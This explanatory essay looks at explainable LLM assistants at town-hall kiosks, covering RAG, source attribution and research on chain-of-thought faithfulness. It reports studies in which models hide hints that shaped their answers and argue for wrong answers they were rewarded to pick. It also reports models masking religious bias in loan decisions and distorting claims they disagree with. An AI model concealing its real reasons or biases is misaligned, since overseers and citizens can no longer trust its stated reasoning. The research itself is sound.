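# What explainable AI assistants at public-service kiosks can offer citizens, and where they fall short

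## What is an explainable assistant at a public-service kiosk?

A public-service kiosk is a shared self-service machine in a town hall, library or benefits office, which visitors use by touch or speech. Many kiosks issue queue tickets, take payments or show fixed pages. Some now also answer questions in ordinary language using a large language model (LLM), a system trained on large amounts of text that writes an answer one piece at a time. The assistant is the whole service a citizen talks to, including the model, the documents it searches, its instructions and its screen or voice. An explainable assistant also shows why its answer is right, where the answer came from, or how the machine produced it.

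According to *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), people once took their questions to civil servants in person or by telephone, then turned to search engines and government websites as the internet spread. A similar move to AI is now under way. Several governments run national AI assistants in apps and on websites, and a few kiosks also exist. In *From Front Desk to AI Assistant*, the software company Sirma describes a voice-enabled kiosk for Bulgarian town halls.

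### From a spoken question to a written answer

Suppose a woman at her town hall's kiosk says that she is 71 and receives housing allowance, and asks whether she can get the cheaper parking permit. In this invented town, residents who receive housing allowance pay half price, regardless of age, if the car is registered to their address.

If she speaks, speech-recognition software turns the sound into text; if she types on the screen, that step isn't needed. The question is then checked, as happens in GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's assistant. According to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the public record of the system from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the software scans each question for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and rejects the question if it finds one. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), from the Government Digital Service, the unit that builds the assistant,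 explains that the language model then sorts the remaining questions by type, so that the system can respond differently to a greeting, a request for advice and a question that official guidance can answer.

The parking question is of the last type, so the assistant searches its documents. Most of the work for that search happened long before the woman arrived. The operator chose which documents the assistant could use, left out those likely to contain personal data, and cut the rest into short passages. GOV.UK Chat's store held about 100,000 pages, split into roughly 700,000 passages, when DSIT published its record in October 2025. A separate model turned each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

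The same model then turns the question into a list of numbers, and the search picks the passages whose lists are closest to it. One common measure of closeness treats the two lists as arrows, q for the question and d for the document passage, and takes the cosine of the angle between them, q·d / (|q||d|). The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. This method lets a search for "cheaper parking permit" find a page headed "Concessions for residents' bays", even though the two phrases share no words.

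The software then combines the woman's question, the passages that the search found, and the system instructions into one long text for the model, called the prompt. The operator wrote the system instructions beforehand, and visitors do not normally see them. They might tell the model to answer only from the passages, cite them and use plain words. Engineers call this process of searching first and then writing an answer retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It does not change the model itself, as the UK government's guide to RAG systems in its *AI Insights* series points out. It gives the model outside material when someone asks a question, so a council that changes its parking rules can replace a page without retraining the model.

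The model writes its answer by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It breaks the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, turns them into numbers, and uses all of them to compute a probability for every token that could come next. After "half price, provided the car's", the token "registration" might get a probability of 0.7 and "owner" 0.1. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. Some models first write out their working, called a reasoning trace, in the same way. The companion guide to generative AI in *AI Insights* notes that such systems produce the most likely output for a given input, which can be wrong.

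RAG reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. If the search returns last year's parking page, the model will probably write a fluent answer based on last year's rule. If the passages are incomplete or contradict one another, it may invent details. System instructions have limits too, because they are part of the prompt and only change how likely the model is to give a particular answer. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) measured this on an Icelandic public service that answers questions about the European Union. Listing trusted websites in the instructions raised the share of citations to those sites from 12% to only 21%. Some operators therefore add a final check. In GOV.UK Chat, another language model reviews the draft for tone, quality and unwanted advice before the user sees it.

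The kiosk finally shows the woman its answer: yes, she can have the permit at half price if the car's registration shows her address.

### Four things people call an explanation

There is no settled view of what explanation should appear beneath that answer. *Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) gathers competing definitions of "explanation" from the research literature and finds no consensus among them. For the parking question, it is useful to distinguish four possible explanations, because each can be good while the others are bad or missing.

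A justification is an argument that the answer is correct. Here it might read: "You qualify because you receive housing allowance, and the reduction covers everyone who does." It appeals to a rule that extends beyond the case in hand, which is what lawyers expect of a reason, according to *The Case Against Explainability* (2023). The woman can see which fact about her mattered and correct it if the kiosk got it wrong. But the model writes the justification in the same way as the answer, token by token. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) notes that a system may write the answer first, the explanation first, or both together. When the answer comes first, it is already fixed when the model writes the explanation, so if the kiosk had wrongly answered no, it could have given an equally fluent reason for that answer.

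A pointer to the source is a link, a page title or a quoted passage, here the council's page on parking reductions, and contains no argument. GOV.UK Chat has a similar component under the heading "check this answer". The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) says the designers introduced it to limit the harm from false statements that the system presents as fact. The pointer helps only if the woman follows it and the page is current and supports the answer.

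Another kind of explanation describes how the system produced the answer. Part of this is easy to provide, because the software can log which passages the search found, which instructions were in the prompt and which version of the model ran. It is much harder to report what happened inside the model between prompt and answer. A sentence on the screen that begins "I looked at your housing allowance and then..." is more generated text rather than a record of that process.

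Researchers judge such explanations by their faithfulness, the degree to which they reflect what actually caused the model's answer. They distinguish this from plausibility, the degree to which an explanation seems convincing to a reader. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) tests faithfulness by comparing the concepts that an explanation implies were influential with those that actually were. Researchers can identify the influential concepts by changing one thing in the question and seeing whether the answer changes. Suppose the kiosk explains a yes by citing only the housing allowance, but answers no when the age in the same question is changed from seventy-one to thirty-five. The explanation was plausible and stated the council's rule correctly, but it was not faithful because it left out age, which influenced the answer.

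That last possibility shows why Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, adds truthfulness, agreement with the facts, as a separate property. In the reverse case, a kiosk uses last year's page and reports that it did, giving a faithful explanation of a wrong answer. Truthfulness matters more to a resident who only wants to know what to pay, while faithfulness matters more to whoever has to find out why the machine goes wrong or whether it treats older people differently.

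An authority's reasons for a decision about a person are separate from a kiosk assistant's explanations. Suppose the woman applies for the permit and the parking office refuses because the car is in her daughter's name at another address. The refusal letter should give the office's reasons, which do not include the kiosk's earlier "yes, if". DSIT's record makes the same distinction for GOV.UK Chat, which summarises guidance and neither makes nor assists decisions. Duties to give reasons apply to the decision. For example, Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016) requires the Union's own administration to give reasons for its decisions.

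Some writers would reserve the word "explanation" for an account of how a decision was reached, and call the reasons that make it acceptable a "justification". Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, a study of what records of decisions must contain, credits Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) with developing this distinction in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*. Everyday speech and most screens blur the two. A box labelled "Why this answer?" may hold a justification that readers take for an account of how the machine works.

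### Three things people call transparency

"Transparency" is also an imprecise term. At its most basic, it means that people know they are talking to a machine. *About GOV.UK Chat* tells users that the tool is artificial intelligence, that it can make mistakes and that they should double-check its answers. A sign on the town hall kiosk, or a sentence at the start of the spoken exchange, could give the same warning, but it wouldn't tell the woman whether this particular answer is sound.

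People also use "explainable" to mean that a citizen can learn why the machine gave a particular answer, but they disagree about which kind of explanation serves the citizen best. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue against aiming for openness about an algorithm's inner workings, because fairness and the chance to contest a result depend more on understanding why the decision is correct. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolarova and Schmude (2025) likewise hold that contesting a decision requires transparency about its rationale as well as about the system. Both arguments concern algorithms that make decisions. They also apply to an assistant that only gives information, though less strongly, because the woman can still apply for her permit whatever the kiosk tells her.

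In the remaining sense, an assistant is explainable if people can find out how the public body runs and checks it. DSIT's record names the model and its supplier, gives the storage period for questions and answers (twelve months), and describes the tests for accuracy and deliberate misuse. Hardly anyone will read such a document at a kiosk. Its readers are journalists, auditors, councillors and researchers, who can ask questions that no single user is in a position to ask, such as how often the parking answers are wrong. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Wortman Vaughan, 2023) notes that different people seek understanding for different goals, and lists reports on the model, published test results, explanations and statements of uncertainty as separate ways to provide it.

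### Trust, and being worth trusting

Public bodies often hope that explanations will increase trust, which is the user's attitude toward the service. Trustworthiness is whether the service reliably does what people count on it to do. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) stresses that both vary with the task. A resident may therefore sensibly trust the kiosk on opening hours but doubt it on permits. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) notes that people may trust systems that have done little to deserve it and withhold trust from systems that have earned it.

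*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) considers trust in a system warranted if it would change when the system's trustworthiness changed. If the council mistakenly loaded last year's parking rules into the kiosk and residents trusted its answers exactly as before, their trust would rest on something other than the kiosk's trustworthiness, such as its pleasant voice, its fluent reasons, or the town's coat of arms on the screen. They may not have been trusting the machine, since people often trust or distrust those responsible for an AI system, as *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) observes.

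This is why raising trust without improving the answers is not an achievement in itself. People who trust a kiosk more than it deserves may accept its wrong answers, which is called overreliance. The woman pays half price for a permit when she was not entitled to the discount, and is later asked to pay the difference. Other people trust a good service too little and go without help they could have had, and *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) counts this disuse as a related error. More trust would help them, but only because it would bring their attitude closer to what the service deserves. The aim in both cases is appropriate reliance, which means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, and a questionnaire that asks people how much they trust the kiosk cannot measure it.

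### The promise, and the evidence so far

Supporters first point to how hard it is to deal with government. Liz Kendall, the UK technology secretary, told Computer Weekly that "navigating government has felt like a full-time job". According to the official description of GOV.UK Chat, which Civil Service World quotes in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, users can ask questions in plain language and get "instant, clear and reliable answers" from official information. That is a real improvement on a search box for someone who does not know that her reduction is called a "concession". Sirma adds that voice and a choice of languages help elderly residents and foreign citizens.

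One argument for explanations is that citizens need not take an answer on trust if it comes with its sources. Bello and colleagues expect language models to put technical explanations into words that non-experts can follow. Others also hope for a more open government. *OGD4All* (2026), a system that lets people question public geographic data in ordinary language, logs its reasoning traces and the code it runs, which its developers describe as transparency by design. Herrera goes furthest and wants explanation to become a "civic infrastructure" through which people can contest what AI systems tell them. These are aims and design arguments, and experiments are needed to test whether citizens check, understand or contest more as a result.

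Few experiments have taken place in anything like a town hall. Many are online studies in which people read prepared material. The main study in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), for example, measured how well 128 participants felt they understood explanations that a model had written in advance, and how far they trusted them. The participants never talked to the model. Benchmarks such as *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* test models' answers without involving citizens. In the Icelandic study, the service had no users yet, so a language model composed the questions and five experts made 551 assessments of the answers. *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact* (2025) did gather citizens' views of a big city's chatbot for non-emergency requests.

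Government pilots come closer to real use, but the public could reach GOV.UK Chat only through a phone app. Its users could open a source on their own device and read it at leisure, which someone at a shared screen with a queue behind them may not be able to do. Little has been published about kiosks themselves, and some of it comes from sellers. Sirma, for example, reports shorter queues and fewer front-desk enquiries for a product it hopes other municipalities will buy.

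## Can the assistant say how it reached an answer?

When a kiosk tells a citizen "You qualify because you receive housing allowance", nobody has looked inside the model to find that reason. The model carries out billions of multiplications to produce an answer, and none of them is labelled with what it means. Developers therefore use substitutes. They ask the model to write a reason, they show the working it wrote before answering, or they rerun it without some of the documents to see how the answer changes.

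### A reason written after the answer

The simplest method is to ask the model. After it answers, the software adds a request such as "Explain briefly why this is correct", and the model writes an explanation with the answer already fixed. Some of the numbers from the earlier computation are still available to the model, so the explanation may draw on what produced the answer, but nothing in the procedure ensures that it does.

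Asking an assistant to give its reasons before its answer may not show how it reached that answer, because the answer can be set before the model writes any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested for this in five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, using questions with two possible answers. They used a simple formula to predict each final answer from the model's activations (the numbers passing through the network) just before the reasoning began. They scored the formula by how often it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was above 0.98 for every model on spotting anachronisms and on judging social behaviour, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where writing out the steps generally improved accuracy most.

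Cox and colleagues then pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model was writing. The answer often flipped, and in many cases the reasoning changed to suit it. One model, pushed towards the wrong answer to a question about sport, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The models were much smaller than those governments tend to use, and a kiosk's answers are rarely just yes or no. Still, the parking question needs one fact and one rule, so it is more like the tasks where the answer came early than like a long deduction.

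### Reasoning traces and their summaries

The model writes a reasoning trace before its answer, and every token in the trace becomes input for the tokens that follow. If the model writes "her age is irrelevant here", that sentence can change what it writes next. A reason written after the answer can't influence it. The trace still may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer, though many researchers treat it as one. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought (CoT), the usual technical name for this kind of written reasoning, also presented it as a way of interpreting the model.

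But a trace is rough working, not a reliable record of how the model reached its answer. The model can use something in the prompt without writing it down, and it can write steps that make no difference to the answer. The visitor usually sees only a summary of the trace, which is also generated text and may leave out an important step. Evidence that a model's traces are faithful therefore doesn't automatically apply to the three steps that a kiosk displays under "How I worked this out".

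### Scoring the documents

With RAG there is another option, because the operator can take the documents away one at a time. Suppose the search found the council's fee table and its eligibility rule, and the model answered that the permit costs £40. The software keeps that answer fixed, feeds it back through the model and reads off its probability. Then it does the same with one document missing. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) puts the question as how much less likely the exact answer would become without that document. The score for document i is

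ln(p with all documents / p without document i).

Suppose the answer has probability 0.80 when the assistant has both the fee table and the eligibility rule. Without the fee table, the probability drops to 0.10, so the table scores ln(0.80/0.10) = 2.08. Without the eligibility rule, it drops to 0.76, so the rule scores ln(0.80/0.76) = 0.05. A score of zero means that removing the document made no difference. Long answers have tiny probabilities because each extra token multiplies the probability by another fraction, so *The Laws of Context Allocation* also divides the score by the number of tokens. The method takes fairly little compute. *Jevidence* (2026) counts one run for the full input plus one for each removal, or eleven runs for ten documents.

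The screen didn't show that the answer barely depended on the eligibility rule, but a council officer could learn this from these two numbers. Perhaps the model quotes £40 to anyone who asks, or perhaps the fee table repeats the rule, so the model still had that information when the rule was removed.

This method can fail when more than one document contains the same fact. Suppose the council prints the £40 fee both in its table and on its parking page. If either one is removed, the probability stays at 0.80, because the model can read the fee in the other. Both documents score ln(0.80/0.80) = 0, although the answer came from them. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) describes the same failure for two copyright owners whose works in a model's training data are nearly identical. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) reports it in long visual documents, where covering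 one region at a time hid the model's dependence on a repeated fact. Council websites repeat their fees on forms, news pages and leaflets, so this would happen often at a kiosk.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings, handles the repeated fee better. It averages what each document adds across every order in which the documents could arrive. In the example, the answer has probability 0.1 with neither document and 0.8 with the table, the page or both. Whichever document arrives first adds 0.7 and the other adds nothing, so each gets (0.7 + 0)/2 = 0.35. The two shares add up to the whole gain, and equal contributors get equal credit. According to *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025), these are two of the four conditions that only the Shapley value satisfies.

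Testing every combination of retrieved documents requires many model runs, since two documents have four combinations and ten have 1,024. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) tests a sample of the combinations instead, using about ten runs per document. It acknowledges that its calculation assumes the documents are independent, although documents found for the same question tend to overlap. *MaxShapley* (2025) uses less than 6% of the resources needed for the full calculation by scoring once how well each source supports each point in the answer. However, this score doesn't show whether the model used the source, because a page can support a fee that the model took from somewhere else.

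An answer may come from the model's own training rather than from the documents it was given. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, point out that a document can support an answer and still get an attribution score near zero if the model learned the same fact in training. They tried four scoring methods on Llama 3 8B and two Qwen3 models, and none reliably separated what came from the documents from what came from training. At a kiosk, this would presumably affect answers about a national tax rate, which appears all over the web, more than answers about one town's parking fee.

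Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, avoided the problem by replacing a value in the retrieved passages with a false one, instead of removing it, and asking again. If the model repeated the false value, it had used the passages, and if it gave the original, it had answered from memory. Across five Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory. In all but the smallest models, these claims usually still carried a citation. The removal score hardly distinguished them from the rest, at 0.54 to 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

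Qwen2.5-7B also answered from memory more often when the change was larger. It did so in 4.6% of cases when the false date was two to five years off, and in 16.3% when it was more than a century off. An out-of-date fee is usually a small change, so a model like this would mostly follow the old page. The operator could then use a substitution test to trace the error to that page, but showing a figure such as 2.08 on the screen would not help a visitor.

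### Planting a hint

To judge whether a stated reason is faithful, researchers need to know what caused the answer without relying on what the model wrote. One way is to plant the cause themselves, as Turpin and colleagues did in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature, and the feature changed the answers without appearing in the reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments that changed the reasoning itself. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, added mistakes and reworded it, and found that its influence on the answer varied substantially between tasks.

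Both papers came before models trained to reason at length. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic ran the hint test on two such models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Its researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were innocent, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours answer A. Others were less so, such as a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and giving it the answer. The researchers then counted how often the trace mentioned the hint when the model had used it.

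Claude's traces mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1's 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, Claude's mentioned it 41% of the time and R1's 19%. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Training Claude to use its reasoning more on hard maths and coding problems at first increased how often it mentioned the hint, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

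In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for picking wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do this in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they disclosed it less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often argued for the wrong answer in their reasoning traces. In Anthropic's example, a medical question about what increases the risk of cancer comes with a hint pointing to fish, and the model makes a long case for fish in its trace.

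Anthropic calls these scenarios somewhat contrived, and both models date from early 2025 and now have successors. Young's *Lie to Me* extended the test to 12 newer or comparable models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint over 41,832 runs. Disclosure varied widely by model, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted it better than its size did. Disclosure also varied by the kind of hint. Traces mentioned a supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time and an expert's opinion 53.9% of the time.

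Visitors to a kiosk give hints like this without meaning to. "The man at the desk said it's free for over-seventies" is an opinion from an apparent authority, and it could influence the assistant's answer. The assistant might then cite a rule as its reason on the screen and not mention what the man said.

The answer a visitor sees is also less informative than the trace the operator can read. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young took 10,506 cases in which the same 12 models had followed a misleading hint, and searched the trace and the visible answer separately for words that referred to it. Only the trace contained such words in 55.4% of cases, both did in 32.4%, neither did in 11.8%, and only the answer did in 0.5%. The models again differed greatly. Only the trace referred to the hint in 93.0% of cases for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. A word search is crude,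 since a trace can contain the word "professor" without treating the professor's view as decisive. But a council that wants to know what influenced an answer should keep the traces as well as the text shown on screen.

Models can contradict themselves even without a planted hint. Arcuschin et al. (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. At least one of those answers must be wrong, but a visitor who asked only one of the questions would have no reason to doubt the answer.

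### What counts as mentioning it

The percentages above depend on a person or program deciding whether a trace acknowledged the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 traces. A search for set phrases rated 74.4% of them faithful. Adding a panel of language models to settle the remaining cases raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, asked to judge whether the hint was a reason for the answer, rated 69.7% faithful.

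The two methods disagree more on some types of hint than the averages show. For hints that appealed to an expert's opinion, the panel method rated 97.3% of traces faithful, while Claude rated 53.9% faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under one method and seventh under the other. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as faithful. Under one method, the trace only has to mention the expert, while under the other it has to treat the expert's opinion as a reason for the answer.

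*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) goes further and rejects the inference that a trace is unfaithful because it didn't mention the hint. That inference assumes that a model's computation could be written out as a neat series of steps. The objection has some force against precise rankings of models, but less against the practical worry, because even the most generous of Young's methods found that about one trace in six didn't acknowledge something that had changed the answer. A supplier who tells a council that its assistant is "90% faithful" should at least have to say who or what judged the traces.

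### Deleting the steps

The other common test alters the reasoning instead of the question. If the answer stays the same after a step is removed, it didn't depend on that step, or at least not on that step alone. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, ran this test on 16 models on up to six tasks, removing one sentence of reasoning at a time.

Some models' answers depend on the reasoning they write out. Removing a sentence of that reasoning changed the answer from OpenAI's o4-mini 74% to 88% of the time on five of the six tasks, and did so 91% to 93% of the time for two versions of DeepSeek-R1 on school maths problems. Other models' answers changed far less often. For GPT-5.4, the rate was 0.1% when it judged whether a review was positive and 8.8% on the maths problems. For Claude Opus 4.6-R, it was 14.8% on the reviews, 4.8% on the maths problems, and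 less than 2% on medical questions, where the model wrote out its diagnostic steps. Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning of this kind decorative.

That word may be too strong. Deleting one sentence at a time can miss information that matters, just as deleting one document at a time can, because a fact that appears in two sentences survives the loss of either. The paper's own results for Kimi-K2.5 suggest as much. The model solved 96% of the maths problems with written reasoning and 2% without it, yet removing any one sentence changed the answer only about 1% of the time. The reasoning as a whole clearly mattered, but a reader couldn't point to a particular line that the answer depended on, even though a displayed list of steps encourages people to do so.

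Two of their other findings are more directly useful to a kiosk operator. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary made it write more steps but barely changed the result (15.4% against 14.1%), so an operator can't expect to get faithful reasons just by asking for them in the system instructions. The kind of question did make a difference. In invented tasks, three of the models with supposedly decorative reasoning depended more on their steps when the evidence conflicted than when a single cue decided the answer. Claude Opus, for instance, went from 3% to 35%. If that carries over, the steps shown for a resident who meets one condition and fails another deserve more attention than the steps shown for a simple fee.

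In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning traces off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. They studied gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B on maths, logic and science problems, and kept only traces in which the reasoning had helped. The final answer usually appeared abruptly, often after a single sentence, and then did not change. Gemma reached it after 13% to 23% of the trace on average, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

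To check this, they altered a fifth of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition maths. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when the altered numbers came before the turning point, and in 95% when they came after it. Much of the later text consisted of doubts and rechecking. A visitor may well be reassured by a line like "let me verify that against the rule", but by that point the written reasoning had mostly stopped affecting the answer.

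### The case for reading traces anyway

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson from the hint studies. Its paper *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) argues that a hint like "the professor says A" is so simple that the model can use it without writing anything down. A trace should be informative for problems that need working out, because the model uses it as a tool to solve them.

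METR tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B. It replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard maths problems that the models couldn't solve or guess, and wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. For example, it hid the answer in a sum inside a programmer's notes for one clue, and in a brainteaser in an email for another. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complicated for the model to use without written working. METR found only three traces that plausibly left out both the working and the clue.

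It also gave the traces to another model, OpenAI's o3, without showing it the clues. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and 96.2% of those that hadn't. It did almost as well on the simplest clues, which the traces often did not acknowledge.

METR's standard is looser than Anthropic's. METR accepts a trace that shows every major step even if it misstates where the information came from. In one of METR's made-up examples, the model says the information came from a dream. METR also had to use what it calls a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues. The looser standard is probably right for a council's engineers who read traces to find out what went wrong.

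This evidence is less reassuring about the parking kiosk. An instruction such as "steer people towards the online form" requires no reasoning steps, so a model could follow it without mentioning it in its trace. The 99% detection rate may not apply either, because a trace that recommends the online form looks normal, unlike one that reaches the answer to an unsolvable maths problem without solving it.

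There is also direct evidence in favour of the reasons that models give to users. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Other language models played the observer. They guessed the tested model's answer to the second case, once with its explanation of the first and once without. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

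(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the score is the gain of 0.09 divided by the largest possible gain of 0.30, which is 0.30. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some real information about what drives its answers, beyond a plausible story that any good writer could have supplied.

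Even so, between 5% and 15% of explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not actively intervening. When the men and women swapped places, it swerved and killed the men again. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. The principle was reasonable, so someone who read only the first case would have no reason to object.

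### Does a citizen need to know?

One could argue that this matters little to a resident, who needs a correct legal reason rather than an account of the model's computation. Muralidharan and Savulescu's case for justifications over openness about inner workings supports this view, and people don't ask a parking clerk to describe what happened in his brain.

For the parking permit, the reply seems right to me as far as it goes. The woman can read the short, public rule that residents on housing allowance pay half price if the car is registered to their address, and she knows whether she meets both conditions. If she does, she is entitled to the reduction even if her age led the model to answer yes. A faithful trace of the model's reasoning wouldn't have settled whether she qualifies anyway. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) found only weak or inconsistent links between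 unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers in maths and multi-step questions.

A legal justification is enough only if the woman can read the rule and the rule covers the whole answer. Suppose the operator's system instructions tell the model not to mention the town's hardship fund unless a visitor names it. The woman asks for help with the cost of parking, and the assistant shows her the half-price permit and the correct rule for it. Everything on the screen is true, but because of an instruction she has never seen, she leaves without learning that the fund would have paid the other half. The legal justification supports what the answer includes but doesn't explain what it omits. The hint studies give little reason to expect the model to disclose the instruction, since system instructions are also prompt text that can shape an answer without being mentioned.

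An assistant's explanation can also leave out a bias that affected its decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide on job applicants, loans and university admissions, and changed one attribute at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 received two loan applications that differed only in one sentence about religion. It refused one, citing the applicant's ratio of debt to income, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Either reason would seem acceptable to someone who saw only that application. Over 2,500 invented applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision differed within a pair, it cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses.

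A fixed parking rule leaves much less room for judgement than a lending decision does. A kiosk that only gives information also doesn't refuse anyone, so the risk is more likely to lie in subtler differences in treatment, such as which visitors the assistant encourages to apply and whose questions it answers more fully.

The reply also assumes that the rule on the screen is the council's rule. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise 940 pairs of documents that differed only in that one made a claim the model would accept and the other a claim it would reject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the claims it would reject as written 66.7% of the time, 32.3 percentage points less often than the claims it would accept. When asked to reason first, Claude mostly argued in its traces that the source was misinformation. When GPT-4o failed, its trace typically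 discussed structure and style without mentioning that the summary would change the claim.

Many of those documents contained falsehoods or prejudice, and a parking rule is far less likely to draw objections from a model. But the model could still make an unusual local rule look like the more common national one, and the woman would notice only if she read the council's page.

A visitor cannot detect a hidden instruction or a bias from the screen, even if the assistant's stated reason is convincing. The council can look up the instructions, and it can test for bias by asking the same question many times with only the age or the name changed. It would need a lot of questions. It took a test on 2,500 applications to establish a difference of 3.7 points, which no visitor would see in a single answer.

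## Can a citizen check an answer by its sources?

The main practical argument for showing sources is that a visitor can't look inside the model but can open the council page listed under the answer and read the rule herself. This check can fail. The link may be wrong, the page may not support the answer, the page may support an answer that the model took from somewhere else, or the page itself may be unreliable. Opening the link exposes only some of these failures.

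### How a citation gets attached

Many assistants that use RAG have the model write its own citations. The software numbers the passages that the search found, and the system instructions require the model to end each sentence with the number of the passage that supports it. The model predicts "[2]" as it predicts any other token, and the software turns the 2 into a page title and a link. The Icelandic public service that Einarsson and colleagues studied works like this when it answers from its own archive. When the service searches the open web, the model writes the whole list of references, including the web addresses, so it can make more mistakes.

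Other systems add sources after the model has finished its answer, using a separate program to find pages that resemble it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, built such a system for an experiment on trust. They sent ChatGPT's finished answer to Google and listed the top results as its citations. These pages may well support the answer, but the model didn't use the search results to write it.

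Neither method checks that the sentence and the page agree. An operator who wants that check has to add it.

### Links that lead nowhere

Chatbots used to invent references often, but leading systems now seldom do. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) examined conversations that users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek had donated for research, and found that 1% to 2% of the cited links were made up. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, 11 of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Links from those 11 worked at least 94% of the time, and only one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links failed.

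A kiosk that uses only the council's own pages is less likely to give invented links, because the software supplies the addresses. A more likely problem is that links break when the council reorganises its website and the assistant keeps the old addresses. A broken link leaves the visitor without a source, but at least she can see that it doesn't work.

### Pages that do not support the answer

Citizens will find it much harder to notice the problem when a link works and leads to a page on the right subject, but the page doesn't contain the fact in question. Onweller and colleagues had AI models research 130 questions on the web and write reports with citations. Another language model then compared each sentence with the page it cited. For the 11 commercial models, the page was on the right topic at least 80% of the time, but it supported the facts in the sentence only 39% to 77% of the time.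 Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, GPT-5 Mini scored lowest, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%.

More searching made the citations less reliable. When GPT-5.4 could take at most two steps, such as searches, the cited pages supported 79% of its sentences. With a limit of 150 steps, they supported 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages stayed on topic, so a reader who only glanced at them would not have noticed the decline.

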